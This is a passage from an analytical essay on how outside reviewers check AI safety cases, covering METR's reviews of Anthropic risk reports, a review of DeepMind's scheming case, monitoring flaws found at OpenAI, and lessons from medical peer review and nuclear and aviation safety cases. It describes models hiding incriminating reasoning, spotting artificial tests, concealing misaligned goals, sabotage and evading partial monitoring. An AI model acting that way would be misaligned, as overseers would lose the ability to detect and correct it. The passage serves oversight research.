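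|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Danger | Sabotage by the model | Sabotage by the model | Automated research |
| Anthropic's rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| Issues in METR's final version | 9 minor, 3 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |
| METR's view of the rating | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

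None of the three reviews lists a critical issue. This is partly because the scale rates issues by their effect on the conclusion, which METR may believe for reasons other than the developer's argument. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that without outside evidence, the reviewers would probably have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not satisfied them. An issue rated "significant" can therefore be a serious flaw in the developer's argument.

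The final counts also leave out issues that Anthropic fixed, or that METR expected it to fix, so they understate how many faults the original drafts contained. An earlier version of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic's revisions improved the safety cases, and in March 2026 they led METR to remove six minor issues and two significant ones. For the March and May reviews, METR published assessments of both the original and the revised text, and it recommends the assessment of the original.

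### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In October 2025, METR mainly questioned how much Anthropic could learn from its models' written reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a model with dangerous goals would probably have shown signs of them. METR replied that leaving out an incriminating thought may not be a complex task. Training could teach a model to do this without a deliberate plan.

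Anthropic's answers to METR strengthened this objection. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. METR's follow-up questions revealed that this might be wrong, and Anthropic revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to compare the checklist responses with accounts from employees who hadn't seen the answers, but it had done only one such interview when it finished the review.

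Some objections required no special access. Anthropic had noted that people could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and took this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this very weak evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report rests on four main claims, and METR agreed with three. It was uncertain about the fourth, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal them. METR expected models to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. The same doubt weakened Anthropic's arguments about three of its eight pathways to catastrophe, because those arguments relied on the assessment.

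METR also objected that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without that threshold, no test result would clearly have counted as a failure, and a reviewer could not calculate a break-even value.

METR learned of weaknesses in some of the measurements through private correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic had asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score its training environments (simulated tasks) from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power or influence. No score exceeded 18, but the scan had failed on a "small minority" of environments, which could have included a harmful one. Anthropic told METR that this minority was 4% of the total. Its staff had done a basic check of these environments and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

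Anthropic also disclosed faults in a test of whether the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention. The model had probably performed worse than reported, which made it slightly less worrying, but the disclosure led METR to expect more undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR found another gap in Anthropic's 2026 list of the assumptions its conclusions depend on. The list omitted the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, which Anthropic had included in 2025. If that assumption were false, the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker.

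One of METR's recommendations was for Anthropic to monitor nearly all use of its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of about 10%. If a model misbehaves in ten sessions and Anthropic checks a random 10% of all sessions, the chance that it checks none of those ten is about 35% (0.9^10).

### A survey of 16 people

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 would not cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that because the model could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers, it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields and concluded that the risk from automating research in any field was very low.

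The main evidence was the survey that 16 Anthropic staff answered. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with any probability from 0% to just under 50%, so it could not support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage. The invented company with the misuse filter would also have too wide a range if its experts said only that fewer than half of the missed attempts would succeed. If just under half succeeded, there would be about 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 severe incidents a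 year, five times the limit.

#### From five dissenters to none

Some participants first chose a higher answer. METR quoted the system card, Anthropic's technical document about the model, and noted that three of the 16 had considered the replacement likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

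METR examined this result twice. In March, it reviewed the sabotage report, which relied on the same survey. It compared Anthropic's "0 of 16" with the system card and called the wording somewhat overstated, but still believed that all five had changed their answers. By May, it had learned from summaries of the follow-up conversations that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

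Anthropic had contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question, but in the opposite direction, their answers would have gone uncorrected. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign in the summaries that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

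The questionnaire may have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff learned from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of the company's AI Safety Levels. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

#### What METR needed for each finding

| Finding in the May 2026 review | Material METR used |
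|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Questionnaire |
| The title, opening and table heading may encourage reassuring answers | Questionnaire |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it reported the question | Questionnaire and risk report |
| Sixteen answers are few | Count of answers |
| Five people first gave a different answer | Counts in the system card |
| One of the five never answered directly | Anthropic's account of the follow-ups |
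| Staff may be poor judges of AI's effect on their work | METR's earlier experiments on productivity |
| AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it | Risk report and knowledge of AI research |
| Anthropic gives no argument for using AI research as a proxy for other fields | Risk report |

The first five findings needed only the questionnaire, the counts and Anthropic's published text. Someone with no knowledge of AI could have reached them in an afternoon, and they are enough to show that the survey could not support "very low".

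The last two concern the inferences around the survey. Research could still become dangerously fast if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, and even a perfect survey about full automation would not rule this out. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, ideally with evidence comparing different fields.

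#### A conclusion that needed outside evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

The model was probably safe in this respect, but Anthropic's safety case had not shown it. This distinction matters most before a release, when a regulator does not yet have months of public use as evidence.

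METR's original review listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue of information. The updated version reports no issues of that kind, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. A regulator who saw only the updated grade would not know that Anthropic's original count was wrong.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It has two main premises:

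- To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on proxy tasks.

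*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the intent of its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It does not appear to have published a reply.

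Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then examined the case's purpose, scope and logic, and built its own model of the system. Two members each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters for every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also brainstormed routes to severe harm and developed four of them in detail. Finally, it drafted three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion.

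#### An undefined harm and an undefined system

DeepMind does not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In other work, it describes severe harm as significant harm to humanity and argues that society should decide what qualifies. Barrett and colleagues replied that nobody can review the claim without a definition. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

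The reviewers also found that DeepMind doesn't specify whether the case covers only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. DeepMind applies the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Company-wide use would give the model access to far more critical systems. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a real decision or written it purely as research.

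It is also unclear how long the case will remain valid. The case depends on the model lacking situational awareness and the abilities needed for stealth, but DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve situational awareness and some of those abilities, because they also make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify which observations would invalidate the case.

#### The premise about human employees

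DeepMind's claim about stealth depends on the further premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind claims that companies' oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them. They called this argument an intuitive analogy.

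The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change passed the ordinary controls and reached a critical system without any stealth.

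Only CrowdStrike counts as severe under the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital's losses were below $1 billion. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. But DeepMind could still reply that a $2 billion loss does not significantly harm humanity, and the safety case contains no definition that would settle the disagreement.

Both incidents were accidents, but they show that a harmful change can pass ordinary oversight, so a model that made such a change deliberately might not need much stealth. The model would still have to identify the right change and get access to make it, and the incidents don't show that it could. The counterexamples therefore undermine DeepMind's premise without showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

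DeepMind cites two works as evidence that experts agree a model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues concluded that these works show, at most, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The works do not establish a "basic" level as the minimum for severe harm.

#### Weighing the evidence formally

Two reviewers also tried confirmation theory, which, unlike the counterexamples, required probabilities. It measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, for example by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". Barrett and colleagues recommend it only if time permits.

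The reviewers judged Assurance 2.0 a success as a review method, but Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop it, co-wrote the paper, so this verdict isn't independent. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests. They could find these faults because DeepMind had published enough for outsiders to examine.

### Reviews since August 2026

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor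 of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with that figure but also with 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR then made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

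For its estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result changes considerably depending on how the benchmarks are treated and which models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) compares the estimate with a lower figure that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. That lower figure did not account for newer, unreleased models.

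| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Range METR considers plausible overall | 1.3 to 3 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about the benchmarks fitted the data roughly equally well, so a reader who relied on the interval would wrongly exclude 1.1.

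METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could also both be true, because they use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would have been without AI. METR compared progress with an earlier period, and the difference could have several causes. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than a factor of 2.

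Staff gave a very different picture in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company equally. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run. A safety case that used the poll answers to estimate the company's progress would therefore be far off, even if staff judged their own productivity correctly.

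Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The findings may have consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against that policy.

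Evaluators have also begun working inside the companies. In a pilot at OpenAI, researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, and their full 61-page report remains private. At Anthropic, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* names Accenture as the first such evaluator, and Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* describes a six-person team from METR. Neither Accenture nor METR appears to have published findings from the work at Anthropic.

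### Which checks found which errors

| Check | What it found | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for definitions | "Severe harm" and the system itself undefined | Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Comparing documents | "0 of 16" left out five earlier answers | METR, March 2026 |
| Reading the questionnaire | Lowest answer too broad to support "very low" | METR, May 2026 |
| Asking for details and records | Training pressure not clearly negligible; 4% of environments unscanned; one survey answer missing | METR, all three reviews |
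| Looking for counterexamples | Severe harm possible without stealth | Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Recalculation | "Not yet by a factor of 2" stood for about 1.97 | METR, on the August 2026 report |
| Testing the system | Vulnerabilities in monitoring | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |

Most faults were in the inference steps, where a developer drew a stronger conclusion than its evidence allowed. Both review teams also found that developers had used one thing to stand for another without enough argument. Anthropic used AI research to stand for other fields, and DeepMind used human employees to stand for AI models. None of the main findings is an arithmetic error, but the developers' arguments contain little arithmetic to check.

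Access mainly affected which factual errors the reviewers could find. Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published material. They found gaps in the definitions and premises, but could not check whether DeepMind had run and recorded its tests correctly. METR could question Anthropic, and in all three of its reviews it found facts that careful reading would not have uncovered, though each time it depended on Anthropic to supply the correction.

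These reviews can't show which method works best, because the two teams examined different safety cases. To compare the methods fairly, a regulator could give the same case to two teams, one with access to the developer and one without, and see which faults each finds.

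## What does such a review miss, and when must the analysis be redone?

Giving one safety case to two teams would show which faults only one of them found, but not how many both missed. To measure that, someone has to know the faults in advance. Medical journals have done this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many their reviewers report.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who responded, at least half found no more than two errors, 16% found none, and nobody found more than five. Godlee and her colleagues mainly wanted to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign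 their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to how many errors the reviewers found.

In a larger experiment in 2008, Schroter and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of randomised medical trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives between 418 and 522 reviewers for each report, and averages from 2.58 to 3.0. Reviewers therefore reported about 30% of the major errors, slightly more than the 25% in the earlier experiment.

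Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the rest. But reviewers also do badly on papers that nobody has tampered with. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

Training reviewers doesn't seem to improve their reviews much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback had no overall effect on review quality. The trials' results conflicted, and dropouts may have distorted all four, so a modest benefit is still possible. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper, with or without training.

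A team of reviewers should find more errors than one reviewer would. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding any given error, and their chances are independent, six reviewers together will find about 88% of errors (1 − 0.7⁶). But some errors are harder to find than others, which lowers the total. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each error in the easier half, and no reviewer would find any in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30% of all errors on average, but six together find almost all of the easier half and none of the rest, or about 50% of the total.

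The invented company's case could contain three separate faults, each large enough to break the limit of 0.01 severe incidents a year. The 300 test attempts could be rewordings of just ten ideas, the testers could have tried the monitor on the wrong kind of attempt, and the table leaves out theft of the model. A reviewer with a 30% chance of finding each fault would miss all three about a third of the time and find all three only about 3% of the time. If the company fixed only the faults the reviewer found and resubmitted the case, the revised version would look better but usually still be wrong.

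These percentages probably understate what a good safety case review can achieve. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case spent about four person-months on it, and METR could ask Anthropic questions, whereas the medical reviewers worked alone for two hours. But medical trial reports are short, follow a familiar format, and come with agreed checklists of what can go wrong, while AI safety cases have none of these advantages. The experiments also tested only for errors that somebody had thought of. To measure how well reviewers spot omissions, a regulator could remove a known pathway to harm from a finished safety case and see which reviewers ask about it.

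### The Reactor Safety Study

Reviews of real analyses are harder to evaluate than experiments, because nobody has a list of the errors. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering attempt to calculate the probabilities and consequences of a wide range of nuclear accidents. After long controversy, the NRC asked seven specialists, including both critics and defenders of the study, to review it, which took about a year. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

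One of their examples concerns the control rods that stop a reactor's chain reaction. The analysts wanted the probability that three particular adjacent rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹², which the analysts took as a lower bound. For an upper bound, they assumed that 1% of single failures have a cause that disables all three, which gives 10⁻⁶. They then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product:

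√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason to prefer one average to the other, and considered the lower bound absurd. A reader could have found this fault in the document with a calculator.

A reader could also have questioned the study's formula for repair times, which allows repairs to take almost no time. Another flaw was that the analysts studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between plants. A reviewer could see this in the study, but had to know the other plants to see why it mattered. Many of them lacked an automatic pump shutdown that, in one of the two reactors studied, cut the calculated probability of a core melt after one type of fault by a factor of ten.

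Lewis and colleagues checked the study's figure for emergency shutdown against operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, one plant had found its shutdown system inoperable during a test, a rate of about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a broken system goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that it is out of action when needed is therefore 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 0.00006, four to five times the study's figure. One event is weak evidence, so the true rate could easily be low enough to agree with the study. Even so, they would not have found this possible discrepancy by recalculation alone.

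Understated uncertainty can hide risk even when the central estimate is right. The study reported medians of log-normal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and have a long tail of high values. It gave its final probability an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. If that range covers the middle 90% of the distribution, the mean is about 1.6 times the median. If the factor were 20, the reported median would stay the same, but the mean would be about 5 times the median, so the expected number of accidents would roughly triple.

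The reviewers said they believed that a factor of 5 was too small, but could not produce a better number in the time available. They had not verified the claim that the many improbable accident sequences left out of the study added up to little, though they had no reason to doubt it. They were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed. They disagreed about unknown sequences. Some thought that several hundred reactor-years of operation would have revealed signs of any large omission, but Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be that confident about so complex a system.

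They did credit the study with identifying small leaks of coolant, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important contributors to risk, and complained that the NRC had not acted on this. Six months after the review, a combination of all three partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A study can correctly identify important contributors to risk even if its estimates of how often accidents happen are unreliable.

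The nuclear industry's reviewers reached a more favourable verdict on the size of the risk. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but its error bars were 13 times too small. Both reviews therefore found that the study had overstated its precision. Lewis agreed when an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* suggested that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

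### The Nimrod safety case

Unlike the Reactor Safety Study, the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, had not received a searching review before the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave reported on it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His report concerned the loss of Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The safety case for the fleet was meant to identify such dangers, and it had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

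The most basic fault was that the work was unfinished. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, shows that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was hazard H73, a fire of the kind that destroyed XV230. At the handover, BAE Systems gave the customer and its independent adviser a misleading impression of how complete the work was. Either could have discovered this without engineering knowledge by counting the open entries.

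The inquest heard a somewhat different account of how people had treated the fire hazard. According to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, fuel had leaked into a dry bay and ignited on a hot air pipe. The officer who had led the air force's project team said that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion there "improbable", and admitted that the grade should have been higher. A reviewer could have asked what evidence supported that grade. Answering would have required the aircraft's maintenance records, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review, reports that nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or had analysed earlier failures of the hot air ducts.

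Haddon-Cave's summary calls the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* attributes much of this to a general belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, which reduced the analysis to a paperwork exercise. It adds that the Ministry of Defence accepted the case with little challenge. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, has an appendix on the episode's shortcomings and traps.

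The London Review of Books compares the Nimrod case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. Inspectors missed two faults in the plan. It included a physically impossible speed for cooling meat, which a plausibility check would have caught. It also left out products the butcher had bought in, and mistakes in handling those caused the outbreak. To find that omission, the inspectors would have had to look around the shop and ask where everything came from.

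### AI tools as reviewers

Software could have counted the Nimrod's open hazards in seconds, and AI tools can read a long safety case in minutes. A clean result is stronger evidence when the tool has high recall, meaning it finds a large share of the real errors. Each false alarm creates more work for the reviewer.

Two audits of AI benchmarks in 2026 give rough limits for AI-assisted checking. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a researcher assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. If the engineers were right, the researcher caught at most 80% of the broken tasks, and fewer if some of the 200 were sound. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and at least 37 of those flags (13%) were false alarms. In the FrontierMath audit, about a third of the problems were flagged, and 42% were eventually corrected or removed. If both figures count the same kind of error,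 they again suggest that the check caught no more than about 80% of the flawed problems.

Even 80% would be far better than the medical reviewers managed, but the AI tool was reviewing benchmark problems, which it can check by running a program or redoing a calculation. It has no comparable way to test whether next year's attacks will resemble the testers' 300 attempts, so its recall for faults in a safety argument could be much lower.

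Most statements in a document are correct, so even a tool that rarely flags correct statements can raise more false alarms than real errors. Suppose a safety case contains 1,000 checkable statements, of which 20 are wrong, and a tool finds 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct statements. It flags 16 real errors and 49 correct statements, so three quarters of its flags are mistaken. A regulator can accept that if a person checks all 65 flags, but that person may stop reading closely after the first dozen false alarms.

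If a developer's case argues that its model has no hidden aims, a reviewer who uses that model to check the case would have to assume this in order to trust the model's review. Even an honest model could share the blind spots of the related models that helped produce the evidence, or accept their mistaken claims, as Anthropic's monitor did in the Mythos 5 case. A regulator should therefore use a model from another developer and plant errors to measure what share of them it finds. This test is less informative if the model might cheat, because it could report the obvious planted errors and omit a real one.

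### Starting from the developer's argument

Regulators who rely on checking have a reasonable case. If a developer declares its assumptions and a reviewer can trace the evidence, the reviewer can find most mistakes, and the developer remains responsible for correcting them. Lewis and colleagues discredited the control-rod estimate without building their own reactor model. A second analysis would also be expensive, and it could repeat the first one's errors because it would use many of the same data and experts. When an input is largely a matter of opinion, an independent estimate may only add another opinion.

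The opposing view is that a reviewer who starts from the developer's framing will miss whatever it leaves out, and so must at least do an independent hazard analysis. The butcher's inspectors could have verified every line of his plan without learning about the bought-in products. Similarly, checking the filters described in Anthropic's February 2026 report would not have led a reader to the contractors' platforms where those filters were off. Reading the developer's list first may also make it harder to think of anything not on it, much as a starting figure can pull experts' estimates towards it.

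Much of this disagreement is about effort, and a hazard analysis takes far less effort than a full set of estimates. Before opening the safety case, a small team can list the ways a system could cause serious harm, then compare its list with the one in the case. It doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. This seems worth doing for every case with severe possible consequences, because omissions are the faults least likely to be found by checking a document.

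The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both sides missed. Suppose the developer lists eight pathways and the reviewers list six, with four on both lists. The developer found four of the reviewers' six, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all pathways, there are 8 ÷ (2/3) = 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten, so about two are still missing. This assumes that the lists are independent and that every pathway is equally easy to think of. In practice both sides will list the obvious ones, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate of missing pathways too low.

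### When to make an independent estimate

An independent hazard list still leaves the developer's numbers as they were. Four circumstances justify the expense of estimating some of them again.

A narrow margin is the most easily recognised reason to redo the analysis. The invented company's tenfold margin can absorb the doubling that comes from using an upper confidence bound for the monitor, but not the 26-fold increase that follows if its 300 attempts are really variations on ten ideas. Because reviewers miss many errors, a clean review isn't enough when one undiscovered error of a familiar kind would overturn the conclusion. Testing the filter and the monitor together would give a better second estimate than another multiplication.

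Sometimes the conclusion depends on an input with no record of how it was estimated. If the company has lost its experts' answers and can't explain how they arrived at 200 attempts a year, the reviewer should estimate that input again, at least well enough to show whether the break-even value of 2,000 is realistic. The reviewer doesn't need to re-estimate an untraceable input if even its worst possible value would keep the result within the limit.

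If the reviewers list a hazard pathway that the developer omitted, they should first work out how likely it would have to be to matter. Theft of the invented company's model, for example, would break the limit if its probability reached about 0.45% a year. Few security specialists would confidently put the probability below that, so this pathway needs a proper estimate. If the reviewers find several such omissions, the developer's search for hazards has failed, and someone should repeat it from the beginning. Adding the missing pathways to the table one by one is probably a mistake.

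Outside evidence can also contradict the developer's figure, as the shutdown record did for the reactor study. If the developer expects two attempts a year to pass its filter but the monitor stops 40, the reviewer should check that both numbers count the same thing and ask the developer to explain the difference. If there is no good explanation, the filter's failure rate should be estimated again from real traffic.

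An independent estimate won't help if nobody can make a better one than the original. If the only way to get a number is to ask a second group of people to guess, a regulator would do better to require a measurement, or a defence strong enough that the number doesn't matter. Until it has one or the other, the regulator should treat the claim as unsupported.

The regulator also has to decide what to do when the two estimates differ. If the company's figure is 0.001 severe incidents a year and the reviewer's is 0.004, both are below the limit, and there is little need to settle the matter. If the reviewer's figure is 0.02, the regulator should find the input that causes the disagreement and ask for better evidence about it, rather than average the two figures. The ordinary average is 0.0105, just above the limit, and the geometric mean is about 0.0045, well below it, so the choice of average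 would determine the result, as it did for the control-rod estimate.

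## What can regulators and auditors demand to see, and how independent are they?

A regulator can get better evidence about one input only if the law requires the developer to supply it or the developer agrees to. So far, access to AI safety cases has depended mostly on developers' consent. Legislators have started to change this, but US states mainly require developers to publish documents and rarely let anyone check the evidence behind them.

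### What the laws require

| Law | Documents the developer must produce | Who receives them | Consequences of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Safety framework; report on each model covered | The European Commission's AI Office | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use | The public, except that the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
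| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework; reports of serious incidents | The public for the framework; the state for incidents | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's rules come closest to a review of the developer's reasoning. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the Code must send the AI Office what amounts to a safety case before putting such a model on the market. This report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the company used, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the company has looked for a qualified one and found none.

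Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. That access can include source code. If these rules covered the invented company with the misuse filter, officials could ask for the logs of its 300 test attempts, though the public might see only a summary.

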